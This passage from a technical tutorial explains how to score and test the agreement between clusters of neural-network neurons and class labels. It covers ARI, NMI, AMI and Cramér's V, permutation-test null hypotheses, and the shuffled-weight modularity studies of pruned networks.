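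The analyst's choices at each step can change a neuron's label. Arithmetic prompts contain more digits than translation prompts, so a neuron labeled "arithmetic" may respond to digits rather than to arithmetic. The analyst also has to reduce hundreds of token activations to one number per passage. A neuron that fires strongly on a single word will look important if the analyst takes the maximum but not the mean. The label may describe either the text that activates the neuron or the text that the neuron makes more likely. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these as separate problems that may need different explanations.

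*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) describes an earlier ranking method that gave every label the same number of neurons. If ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B, the method's top ten would contain five neurons for each label, including three that do not matter for B. A study using this method would find categories of equal size regardless of the model.

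*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. The researchers assigned each neuron to the concept with the highest AUC, after reversing the score where the neuron's activations on the concept were mostly negative. They left out ambiguous tokens for some concepts, and where two classification schemes overlapped, they reported the neuron under one of them. As a control, they replaced the concepts with random sets of tokens and recorded each neuron's highest AUC again. The best of many scores will usually exceed 0.5 by luck, so these random-set scores are a fairer baseline than 0.5 for deciding whether to label a neuron.

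## Which scores measure the agreement between clusters and labels?

Once every neuron has a cluster and a preferred class, a table of the counts for each combination, called a contingency table, can show how well the two groupings match. Here is one for an invented layer of 60 neurons:

| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Cluster 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
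| Cluster 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Each cluster has 20 neurons, of which 12 prefer one class and eight prefer another. Common scores for this table range from 0.11 to 0.62. All of them are correct, but they measure different things and take different values when clusters and classes are unrelated.

*Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) sorts most such scores into three families: those that match whole groups, those that count pairs of objects, and those that measure shared information. In the formulas below, $n_{ij}$ is the number of neurons in cluster $i$ with preferred class $j$, $a_i$ is the size of cluster $i$, $b_j$ is the size of class $j$, and $N$ is the number of neurons.

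### Matching clusters to classes

Purity matches each cluster with its most common class and reports the fraction of neurons that fit:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij}$$

For the table above, purity is 36/60, or 0.60. With three classes, purity can't fall below a third. If we shuffle the preferred classes among the 60 neurons, it averages about 0.42, because one class is usually more common than the others in each cluster by chance. The baseline for the observed 0.60 is therefore 0.42 rather than zero.

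### Counting pairs of neurons

Pair counting avoids having to match clusters with classes. It takes every pair of neurons and asks whether the two share a cluster and whether they share a preferred class. The groupings agree on a pair if the answer is yes both times or no both times. The Rand index is the fraction of pairs on which they agree:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{N_{11} + N_{00}}{T}$$

Here $T = N(N-1)/2$ is the number of pairs, $N_{11}$ is the number that share both a cluster and a class, and $N_{00}$ is the number that share neither. The 60 neurons form 1,770 pairs. Of these, 234 share both and 864 share neither, so the Rand index is 1,098/1,770, or 0.62. Most of the agreement comes from pairs that share neither, which are common whenever there are several groups. If the classes were shuffled, the index would still average 0.56.

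The adjusted Rand index (ARI) of Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, removes that baseline. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster and $B$ the number that share a class. If the classes were shuffled, the number sharing both would average $E = AB/T$. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{N_{11} - E}{\frac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}$$

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the excess that two identical groupings would have. In the example, $A$ and $B$ are both 570 and $E$ is 183.6, so the ARI is 50.4/386.4, or 0.13. Shuffled classes have an average ARI of zero, so about half of all shuffles give a negative score.

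### Measuring shared information

Information scores start from entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about a neuron's group before looking. For the classes it is

$$H(\text{class}) = -\sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\ln\frac{b_j}{N}$$

and the formula for clusters is the same with $a_i$ in place of $b_j$. Three equally common classes have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. (The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty when we learn a neuron's cluster:

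$$\text{MI} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\ln\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

where empty cells contribute nothing. Within any cluster of the example, the class proportions are 60%, 20% and 20%, which have an entropy of 0.95. Learning the cluster therefore removes 0.15 of the original 1.10 nats.

Whether 0.15 is large depends on how much there was to learn, so researchers divide it by an entropy. Dividing by the entropy of the classes gives homogeneity, which is 1 when every cluster contains a single class. Dividing by the entropy of the clusters gives completeness, which is 1 when every class sits inside a single cluster:

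$$h = \frac{\text{MI}}{H(\text{class})}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{MI}}{H(\text{cluster})}$$

The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity $h$ and completeness $c$, $2hc/(h+c)$. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides the mutual information by an average of the two entropies, and it equals the V-measure when that average is the arithmetic mean. In the example both entropies are ln 3, so homogeneity, completeness, V-measure and NMI are all 0.135.

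None of these four scores allows for chance. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, discuss how to correct information scores for it. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the average for shuffled classes from the top and bottom of the fraction, as the ARI does for pairs:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{\text{MI} - E[\text{MI}]}{\frac{1}{2}\left(H(\text{class}) + H(\text{cluster})\right) - E[\text{MI}]}$$

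In the example the shuffled average $E[\text{MI}]$ is about 0.035 nats, so the AMI is about 0.11.

AMI can compare any two groupings of the same objects, including two sets of clusters. For example, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) clustered the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by which features were active in the same stretches of text and once by their directions, and used AMI to measure how far the two clusterings agreed.

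### Why the same table scores 0.13 and 0.40

Cramér's V, which has nothing to do with the V-measure, comes from the chi-squared statistic. Chi-squared compares each cell with the count that we would expect if clusters and classes were unrelated:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j}\frac{(n_{ij} - a_i b_j/N)^2}{a_i b_j/N}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(m-1)}}$$

where $m$ is the number of clusters or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Every expected count in the example is 6.67, chi-squared is 19.2, and V is 0.40, three times the ARI.

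A simple story about how the table might arise explains the gap. Suppose 24 of the 60 neurons follow the classes perfectly, with eight from each class in the matching cluster. The other 36 have no relation to the classes and are spread evenly, four to a cell. The result is exactly the table above. Under this story:

- Cramér's V is the proportion of neurons that follow the classes, which is 0.40.
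- Purity also counts the third of the remaining neurons that land in the right cell by luck, so it is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60.
- The ARI needs both members of a pair to follow the classes, and the proportion of such pairs is about 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. The correction for chance brings this down to 0.13.

When there are as many clusters as classes and all the groups are the same size, the ARI is exactly the square of Cramér's V after correction for chance. Shuffled classes give an average V² of 2/59, or 0.034, so a V of 0.40 corresponds to an ARI of (0.16 − 0.034)/(1 − 0.034), or 0.13. Mutual information is also roughly proportional to V² when the relation is weak. If 20% of the neurons followed the classes instead of 40%, V would fall by half, from 0.40 to 0.20, but NMI would fall by almost three quarters, from 0.135 to 0.035.

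Readers used to correlations can underestimate the agreement behind a low ARI or NMI, and purity can greatly overstate agreement. A rule of thumb such as "above 0.3 is good" therefore cannot carry over from one score to another. In the invented layer, the relation between clusters and classes would easily pass a significance test, but most of the neurons don't take part in it.

### When each class splits into two clusters

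Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, and 20 neurons prefer each of ten classes. The algorithm returns 20 clusters of ten neurons. Every cluster is pure, so each class is split across two clusters.

Purity, homogeneity and Cramér's V are all 1. Completeness is 0.77 (ln 10/ln 20), NMI is 0.87, and AMI is 0.84. ARI is only 0.62, because the clusters separate 1,000 of the 1,900 pairs of neurons that share a class.

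Whether this counts as failure depends on the claim. If the claim is that each cluster serves a single class, the clustering is perfect and the score of 0.62 is misleading. Someone who wanted to inspect the neurons that prefer cats would only need to look at two clusters. The split may even reflect a real distinction that the labels leave out, such as one cluster for cats' faces and another for their bodies. If the claim is that the network has one module per class, the result counts against it, although the method may be at fault. A researcher who asks for 20 clusters when there are ten classes can't get a perfect ARI, whatever the neurons do.

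The ARI alone can't show which kind of mismatch has occurred. Suppose the algorithm had returned five clusters instead, each containing two whole classes. The ARI would be 0.60, almost the same as before, but now no cluster belongs to a single class. Homogeneity and completeness separate the two cases:

| Clustering of the 200 neurons | Homogeneity | Completeness | ARI | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
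| 20 clusters, each half of one class | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 5 clusters, each two whole classes | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Cramér's V is 1 in both cases because it reaches 1 whenever the grouping with fewer groups can be worked out from the other. A V of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the clusters are the same as the classes.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that a score should be asymmetric in cases like these. They consider 27 objects in nine groups of three, which combine into three groups of nine. An object's small group determines its large group, but its large group leaves three possible small groups. The uncorrected mutual information, divided by the entropy of the grouping being predicted, is therefore 1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The symmetric NMI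 is 0.67 in both directions, so it doesn't show this difference.

When the true labels are known, they therefore recommend dividing by the entropy of those labels alone, which is the same division that turns mutual information into homogeneity. They also object to the usual average because it depends on the clustering under evaluation. A clustering that gives more information about the classes can get a lower NMI than another merely because its own entropy is higher.

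The choice of average also changes the score. For the split classes, dividing by the smaller entropy gives an NMI of 1, the arithmetic mean gives 0.87 and the larger entropy gives 0.77. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) lists at least six quantities that researchers have used to normalize mutual information. The scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score* uses the arithmetic mean by default but lets the user change it. An NMI is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which normalization they used.

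### Scores that rise with the number of clusters

Homogeneity also has a serious weakness, because making more clusters can raise it. If an algorithm put each of the 200 neurons in its own cluster, every cluster would be pure and homogeneity would be 1, although the clustering would contain no information about the classes.

The problem appears long before that limit. The next table uses the same 200 neurons and ten equal classes, but with neurons assigned to clusters at random. The scores are averages, so ideally they would all be zero.

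| Random clusters | Purity | Homogeneity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clusters of 10 neurons | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 40 clusters of 5 neurons | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 100 clusters of 2 neurons | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 200 clusters of 1 neuron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0 |

An NMI of 0.31 would be encouraging for ten clusters of 20 neurons, but chance alone produces that score with 40 clusters of five. Cramér's V also rises by chance as the number of clusters grows. If there are at least as many clusters as classes, the average V² for shuffled classes is (number of clusters − 1) / (number of neurons − 1). With 100 clusters of these 200 neurons, that is 99/199, so a typical V is about 0.7.

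This bias can change which method appears to be best. Jerdee and colleagues ran several community-detection algorithms on artificial networks with known communities. One version of modularity maximization, set to favour small groups, found far too many communities on many of the networks. The standard NMI often ranked this version above the ordinary one, whereas their own corrected score ranked the ordinary one higher. Where the communities were so faint that most of the scores indicated complete failure, the standard NMI still indicated some success for the version that found many small groups.

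Their correction, the reduced mutual information, is based on how much a clustering shortens a message. Suppose we want to tell someone the class of each of 200 neurons, and they already know the clusters. Conventional mutual information measures how much shorter the message becomes once the receiver also has the contingency table, but leaves out the length of the message needed to send the table. With 200 single-neuron clusters, the table gives the class of every neuron, so leaving out its length makes a useless clustering look perfect.

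In the split-class example, the message needs one choice among ten classes for each of the 200 neurons if it doesn't use the clusters. With 20 pure clusters, it needs one choice per cluster, which saves 180 choices. Clusters identical to the classes would need ten choices and save 190. The normalized score is therefore 180/190, or about 0.95, a mild penalty for splitting every class. With 200 single-neuron clusters, the message still needs 200 choices, so the score is 0.

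For the 60-neuron table, the reduced score is about 0.05, less than half the AMI, because the information needed to describe its nine unequal cells cancels much of the saving. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2024) continue this work on encoding the table in *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* and have published software for the calculation.

They prefer their score to AMI, arguing that AMI sets its baseline using shuffled tables, which are mostly close to uniform, while tables from real comparisons usually are not. In their tests, however, the two scores led to quite similar conclusions, although AMI gave somewhat higher values where the communities were hardest to detect. For clusters of neurons, using one of these two scores matters more than which one is chosen. AMI's practical advantage is that more readers will know it.

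### Large groups can decide the score

The ARI is zero on average for random clusters of any size, but large groups influence it more because they contain more pairs. A group of 10 neurons contains 45 pairs and a group of 110 contains 5,995. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, point out that misplacing one member of a cluster of size *k* breaks up *k* − 1 pairs, so all pair-counting scores give more weight to errors in large clusters.

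Suppose 110 of the 200 neurons prefer "dog" and the other nine classes have ten neurons each. Clustering A puts all the dog neurons in one cluster, but its nine small clusters each contain a mixture of the other nine classes. Clustering B gives each of the other nine classes its own cluster and splits the dog neurons into two equal clusters.

| | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| A: one large class right, nine small classes scrambled | 0.91 | 0.33 |
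| B: nine small classes right, large class split in half | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A researcher who reports only the ARI would choose A and might write that the clusters match the classes almost perfectly, even though nine out of ten classes have no cluster of their own. Preferred classes can easily be this uneven, so class sizes are worth checking before trusting a high ARI.

Such reversals are also common on real data. Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and used each score to judge which algorithm in each pair came closer to the reference labels. NMI and the ARI disagreed in 15.7% of the comparisons, and the ARI and variation of information, another information score, disagreed in 37.6%.

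They also compared the scores with the results of a live experiment at a news aggregator, which was choosing between two algorithms that group articles about the same event. The first algorithm did better on AMI and the plain Rand index, while the second did better on the ARI and most of the other scores. Users preferred the second. This is only one case, and extra weight on large groups may suit a news service because readers see the biggest stories first. That weighting is a disadvantage if a claim is about every class, including those with few neurons.

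Gösgens and colleagues also tested the scores against a list of mathematical requirements, two of which they consider essential. A score must rise when a clustering changes only in ways that bring it closer to the labels, and random clusterings must get the same average score whatever their cluster sizes. The usual NMI fails the second requirement, and the version of NMI that divides by the larger entropy fails both. The ARI and AMI pass both.

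One of the scores they prefer is the ordinary correlation between "shares a cluster" and "shares a class" over all pairs of neurons, which hardly anyone uses. It equals the ARI for the 60-neuron table, and for the split classes it is 0.67 while the ARI is 0.62. They prefer it because the ARI can rise when the only change is an increase in one kind of disagreement. The difference is small here, so it is reasonable to keep using the ARI because it is more familiar.

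### What counts as random

The chance correction in an adjusted score depends on which random clusterings are considered possible. The ARI and AMI normally use shuffling, which keeps the number and sizes of the clusters fixed. Gates and Ahn work out the correction for two alternatives. One fixes only the number of clusters and treats every division into that many clusters as equally likely. The other allows any division of the neurons. In both cases the class labels can stay fixed while only the clusters vary, which makes sense when a study compares clusters with one set of labels.

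With the class labels fixed, their formulas give the 60-neuron table three different scores:

| What stays fixed in the random clusterings | Average Rand index | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Number and sizes of clusters | 0.563 | 0.13 |
| Number of clusters only | 0.559 | 0.14 |
| Nothing | 0.660 | −0.12 |

On the last line, the same table scores worse than chance. A typical unrestricted division of 60 neurons has about 19 small clusters, which put nearly every pair of neurons in different clusters. Two thirds of pairs do have different classes, so these random clusterings score well on the Rand index. A researcher who asked the algorithm for three clusters would have no reason to compare the result with divisions into 19, so the negative score would not be evidence against a relation between clusters and classes.

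The first two lines hardly differ because the clusters in the example are equal in size, but the lines can diverge when sizes vary. In 35 studies of gene activity in tumours, Gates and Ahn compared the clusters from a standard algorithm with the known tissue types. In seven studies, the clusters matched the tissue types better than chance when the random clusterings kept the cluster sizes, but worse than chance when they kept only the number of clusters. The reverse was true in three others.

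They advise holding fixed whatever the clustering method holds fixed. K-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, and when they ran it 400 times on the same handwritten digits, almost every run produced a different set of sizes. Many methods for clustering neurons end with k-means, so by this reasoning the usual ARI has a slightly wrong baseline for them. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the score under both models and check that the conclusion stays the same.

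### Overlapping clusters and unassigned neurons

All of these formulas assume that each neuron has exactly one cluster and one class. Entering a neuron in the table twice when it belongs to two clusters inflates *N*. It also distorts the correction for chance, because shuffling would treat the two copies as separate neurons that could have different classes.

Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, had the same difficulty with social and technological networks, where people can belong to many groups. They used a generalized NMI that accepts overlapping groups. To compare individual groups, they used the Jaccard score, which is the number of members two groups share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. In the 60-neuron table, cluster 1 and the cat class share 12 neurons, and 28 neurons belong to at least one of them, so the score is 12/28,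 or 0.43. Shuffling would give about 0.20. Because the score compares one cluster with one class at a time, it works however much the groups overlap. But if we take the best class for each cluster, luck raises the result, just as it raises purity.

Neurons without a preferred class cause a different problem. Suppose the layer also has 40 neurons that are never active. A clustering based on activations could well put all of them in a fourth cluster. If the researcher counts "no class" as a fourth class, the ARI rises from 0.13 to 0.66, although the other three clusters match cats, dogs and trucks no better than before. Nearly all of the apparent agreement would come from grouping the inactive neurons together.

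Leaving the 40 neurons out keeps the ARI at 0.13, but omitting neurons can also make a clustering look better than it is. Hric and colleagues scored only the members that appeared in both groupings and acknowledged that this generally raises the score. They reported no score where fewer than 10% of members appeared in both. A sensible rule for neurons is to calculate the main score on those that have both a cluster and a class, and to state what fraction of the layer they make up.

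### Choosing a score

For most claims about neuron clusters, AMI is a good main score because it corrects for chance and gives small classes a fair weight. Homogeneity and completeness can show whether a mismatch comes from mixed clusters or split classes, as long as the researcher also reports their values for shuffled labels. The researcher should always include the contingency table with these scores, since anyone can calculate the other scores from it.

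| Score | Question it answers | 60-neuron table | Split classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | What fraction of neurons prefer the most common class in their cluster? | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Rand index | On what fraction of pairs do clusters and classes agree? | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| ARI | How far does agreement on pairs exceed chance, with large groups counting most? | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information | How much does a neuron's cluster tell us about its class, in nats? | 0.15 | 2.30 |
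| Homogeneity | What fraction of the uncertainty about a neuron's class does its cluster remove? | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | What fraction of the uncertainty about a neuron's cluster does its class remove? | 0.135 | 0.77 |
| NMI or V-measure | How much information do the groupings share, relative to their average entropy? | 0.135 | 0.87 |
| AMI | How far does the shared information exceed chance? | 0.11 | 0.84 |
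| Reduced mutual information | How much shorter do the clusters make a full description of the classes? | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Cramér's V | How strong is the association, on a scale like that of a correlation? | 0.40 | 1.00 |

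## Which null hypothesis should the agreement be tested against?

The 60-neuron table has an ARI of 0.13, but the score means little until we know how often shuffled classes would score at least as high by chance. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the data many times. The result depends on what the researcher shuffles. Shuffling the neurons' preferred classes, which is the usual choice, can make meaningless classes look significant.

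### The permutation test

1. Calculate the agreement score for the real data.
2. Shuffle whatever would be arbitrary if the null hypothesis were true, then calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this to get *m* shuffled scores, and count the number *b* that are at least as high as the real one.
4. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The formula adds 1 because the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 ranks among the *m* shuffled scores, so it ranks first with probability 1/(*m* + 1).

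With 19 shuffles, the p-value can never be below 0.05, because even if the real score beats all of them, *b* is 0 and *p* is 1/20. The same limit applies to ranking a single cluster against 19 random groups, as Hod and colleagues did. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

Many researchers calculate *b*/*m* instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 out of 21 cases, or 9.5%. The error does most harm when there are many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and these will stay significant after any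 correction for the number of tests.

A p-value is calculated assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so the real score can be counted among the shuffled ones by adding 1. *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports that Pesarin and Salmaso object to this because the real score comes from a different distribution if the null hypothesis is false. The choice matters little with enough shuffles, since with 999 it changes *p* by at most 0.001.

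For the 60-neuron table, about one shuffle in a thousand gives an ARI of 0.13 or more, so we can be fairly sure that the preferred classes were not assigned to the neurons at random. This is a weak conclusion, because clusters and preferred classes can agree for many other reasons without the clusters reflecting the classes.

### Six things a researcher can randomize

The table below lists six null hypotheses, roughly from the easiest to reject to the hardest.

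| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | Explanation ruled out if the real score is clearly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred classes, across all neurons | Sizes of clusters and classes | A lucky match between two unrelated groupings |
| Preferred classes, within each layer | Also the clusters and classes found in each layer | Differences between layers |
| Class labels of the images, with preferred classes recalculated | All activations and clusters | Similar neurons sharing a preference whatever the classes are |
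| Image groups, replaced by meaningless groups of similar-looking images | All activations and clusters, and some of the visual similarity within groups | A match with any grouping based on appearance |
| Weights within each layer | Architecture, images and the set of weight values | A match that does not depend on how training arranged the weights |
| The whole network, replaced by untrained ones | Architecture and images | A match that needs no training |

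The order is only approximate, because the last two rows change the network while the others change the classes. A result can pass a test near the bottom of the table and fail one higher up.

Shuffling preferred classes across all neurons is the quickest test, and it uses the same model of chance as the standard ARI and AMI. (The blockmodel entropy test from network science also shuffles labels, but it compares them with the graph directly instead of with clusters.)

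Shuffling within layers matters whenever the clustered neurons come from several layers. Suppose a network has two layers of 30 neurons, and the algorithm returns each layer as a cluster. Neurons in the early layer respond mainly to brightness, and the truck photographs are bright, so 24 of the 30 prefer trucks. In the later layer, 24 of the 30 prefer cats. Fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary shuffles would match the classes this well. But if we shuffle only within layers, the number of neurons preferring each class in each cluster never changes, so every shuffle gives the same score as the real clusters and *p* is 1. Once we know a neuron's layer, its cluster adds no information about its preferred class.

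### The trap of shared activations

A more serious problem arises when the clusters and the preferred classes come from the same activations. Two nearly identical neurons respond alike, so they will land in the same cluster and have the same preferred class, even if the classes are meaningless.

Suppose a layer of 200 neurons consists of 40 sets of five near-copies, and the algorithm finds these sets exactly. We then replace the real class labels by assigning the images at random to ten classes. Each neuron's mean activation is still highest for one of these random classes, if only by a tiny margin, and the same class is highest for its four near-copies, so every cluster is pure. If each random class is the preferred class of four clusters, the AMI is 0.66 and the ARI is 0.33.

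Shuffling the neurons' preferred classes does not reveal the problem. It breaks up the sets of near-copies, so the shuffled AMI is close to zero and the real score is higher than every shuffled one. With 999 shuffles, *p* is 0.001 even though the classes are meaningless. Phipson and Smyth explain that a permutation test assumes the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis. The test fails here because the layer's 200 neurons provide only 40 independent observations.

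Shuffling the image labels catches the error. The researcher keeps every activation and cluster fixed, randomly reassigns the class labels to the images, recalculates each neuron's preferred class, and scores the agreement. In this layer, each shuffle also gives the five near-copies a shared preference, so the shuffled scores are about as high as the original and the p-value is not small. The researcher doesn't need to run the network again, because the activations can be stored once and only the averages recalculated.

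Neurons do not need to be near-copies for this to matter. Take two equally large classes, made by dealing out the images at random. If the activations of two neurons have a correlation of *r* across the images, the probability that both prefer the same class is approximately

$$P(\text{same}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for unrelated neurons, 67% when *r* is 0.5, and 86% when *r* is 0.9. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so collecting more images does not help. Forming the clusters on one half of the images and assigning preferred classes on the other half does not help either, since two neurons that respond alike on one half will usually do so on the other.

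Clusters built from weights can have the same problem, because two neurons with nearly the same incoming weights have nearly the same activations. Clusters based on squared correlations can show the opposite effect, since they may contain neurons with strongly opposed responses, which rarely share a preferred class. Shuffling the image labels gives the right baseline in all of these cases because it leaves the relations between neurons unchanged.

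The test can miss real selectivity. Suppose each of the 40 sets of near-copies responds to only one of the ten true classes. The clusters are again pure, and the AMI is again about 0.66. Random piles produce the same score, so the agreement will not be significant, even though these clusters clearly reflect the classes. This happens because each neuron is labelled only with its preferred class, which leaves out how strongly it prefers that class over the others.

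The researcher can fix this by adding a score for the strength of the preference, such as the highest AUC that a cluster's average activation reaches for any class. With 50 images in each of ten classes, a cluster's best AUC for randomly assigned labels will be about 0.57. A cluster that responds only to cats will have an AUC near 1, so shuffling the image labels easily separates the two cases.

### Groups that look alike but mean nothing

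Images in a real class also look more alike than images grouped at random. Photographs of ships contain a lot of blue, so neurons that respond to blue will tend to fall into one cluster and prefer ships. The agreement between this cluster and the ship class will be much higher than it would be with shuffled image labels. But calling it a ship cluster would be misleading, because its neurons would respond just as well to an empty sea.

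To test for this, the researcher can replace the classes with groups of images that look alike but have no shared meaning. The researcher picks ten images at random as seeds and describes every image by simple properties such as colour, brightness and texture. Each remaining image is then grouped with the seed it most resembles, subject to the groups having the same sizes as the real classes. The researcher can repeat this with new seeds to make hundreds of groupings, then rank the real classes' agreement score among theirs and calculate *p* with the same formula.

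If the real classes score no higher than groups based on chosen visual properties, the clusters may reflect the images' appearance. If they score clearly higher, the clusters match something about the classes that the chosen properties do not capture. That could still be another visual property, such as shape, so the test depends on how well the chosen properties describe the images.

The control groups should not come from the network's own later layers. A classifier brings images of the same class together there, so the groups would largely reproduce the classes and make the test almost impossible to pass. Even groups based on simple properties will overlap with the classes to some extent, because a group built around a seed image of a ship will include other ships. The overlap makes the test stricter than necessary. A researcher can measure it by calculating the AMI between the control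 groups and the real classes.

### Shuffled weights and untrained networks

The remaining nulls concern training. Even an untrained network responds similarly to similar images, so its clusters could partly agree with the classes. To check, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks with random starting weights or with the trained weights shuffled within each layer, including running the images again, forming new clusters and assigning new preferred classes.

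Comparing the raw agreement scores of a trained and an untrained network can be misleading. Training with dropout can create near-copies of neurons, which raise the agreement for any classes, so the trained network could score higher than the untrained one even if its clusters have learned nothing specific to the classes. A fairer comparison subtracts from each network's score the score it gets with shuffled image labels.

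Comparisons with shuffled and untrained networks can also lead to opposite conclusions. Filan and colleagues trained VGG convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and then pruned them by removing the weakest connections. Without dropout or other regularization, the pruned networks had an average normalized cut of 8.13 (lower is better). Untrained networks scored between 8.45 and 8.63, so the trained ones divided more cleanly. But shuffled versions of the trained networks averaged 3.60, which is much cleaner than either. Reporting only the comparison with untrained networks would therefore suggest that training had made these networks modular, and reporting only the shuffles would suggest the reverse.

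Shuffled and untrained networks differ as controls because training changes both the set of weight values and their arrangement. Shuffling a trained network's weights keeps the trained values but destroys their arrangement, while an untrained network has neither the trained values nor the trained arrangement. Shuffled networks are therefore the better control for a claim about how training arranged the connections.

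### A test of clusters that was not a test of classes

The best-known use of shuffled weights shows how easily a sound test can seem to support a claim that was not tested. For *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of their paper, Filan and colleagues trained small networks on three collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. They pruned away 90% of the connections, divided each network into four clusters, and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Each condition had ten networks.

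The normalized cut divided by the number of clusters is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. The last two columns of this table show this average for the trained networks and their shuffled versions.

| Images and training | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Weight leaving a cluster, trained | Weight leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
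| Digits | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| Clothing, with dropout | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| Digits, with dropout | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, with dropout | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

A network that divides more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffles has a p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003. But the digit networks without dropout had only about one percentage point more of their weight inside clusters than the shuffled ones did. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout divided less cleanly than any of their shuffles.

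In the 2021 paper, which replaced this version, Filan and colleagues switched to 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value rose to about 0.02. All five pruned digit networks without dropout beat every shuffle, as did all five clothing networks. The number of clusters explains at least part of the change for digits. With four clusters, seven of ten networks passed, as before, and with seven or ten clusters, all ten did. With two clusters, none passed on either digits or clothing. For CIFAR-10, they switched to the VGG. After pruning, all five networks trained with dropout alone passed, but none of those without dropout did.

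The results also depended on the form of regularization, a technique that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, never scored better than their shuffled versions on digits or clothing. Pruned L1 networks for digits had an average normalized cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 after shuffling. The researchers warn that this kind of training sometimes makes networks look spuriously clusterable. With an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, they sometimes found near-zero cuts, apparently because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The algorithm can then get a low cut by separating these neurons and leaving most of the network whole.

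In a variation on the test, the researchers checked whether pruning alone explained the clusters. Pruning determines which connections exist, and that pattern might divide cleanly whatever the strengths of the surviving connections. The researchers therefore shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps the pattern. In the representative networks they plotted, the trained version still divided more cleanly than the shuffled ones. But networks shuffled this way were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, especially with dropout, so the pattern of surviving connections accounted for part of the result.

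None of these tests used the classes, so a network can pass them even when its labels have nothing to do with the images. Filan and colleagues made 3,000 images out of random pixels and gave each a random label from 0 to 9, which a network can only memorize. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels perfectly, and each had a lower normalized cut than all 50 of its shuffles. Their average cut was 8.75, slightly better than the 8.88 of comparable networks trained on real digits. When there were 60,000 random images, too many to memorize in the time allowed, none of the networks passed.

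The networks therefore developed clusters when they learned something, even if it had no meaningful categories. Scoring better than shuffled weights is evidence that training arranged the connections into groups, but not that those groups follow the classes.

In another experiment, the researchers tested their suspicion that clusters form because different parts of a network process different kinds of input. They trained networks on five classes of digits and five classes of vertical-line pictures, expecting these networks to divide more cleanly than networks trained on digits or lines alone. Instead, the average normalized cut was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. They caution that the line pictures are artificial, so this is only mild evidence against the idea.

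The large ImageNet classifiers in the 2021 paper also show why the number of standard deviations from a null is a poor measure of strength. ResNet-50 had a normalized cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The difference is only 1.4%, but it is dozens of standard deviations. ResNet-18 differed from its shuffles by 7%, but this was only about two standard deviations because its shuffles varied much more.

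### What 954 standard deviations mean

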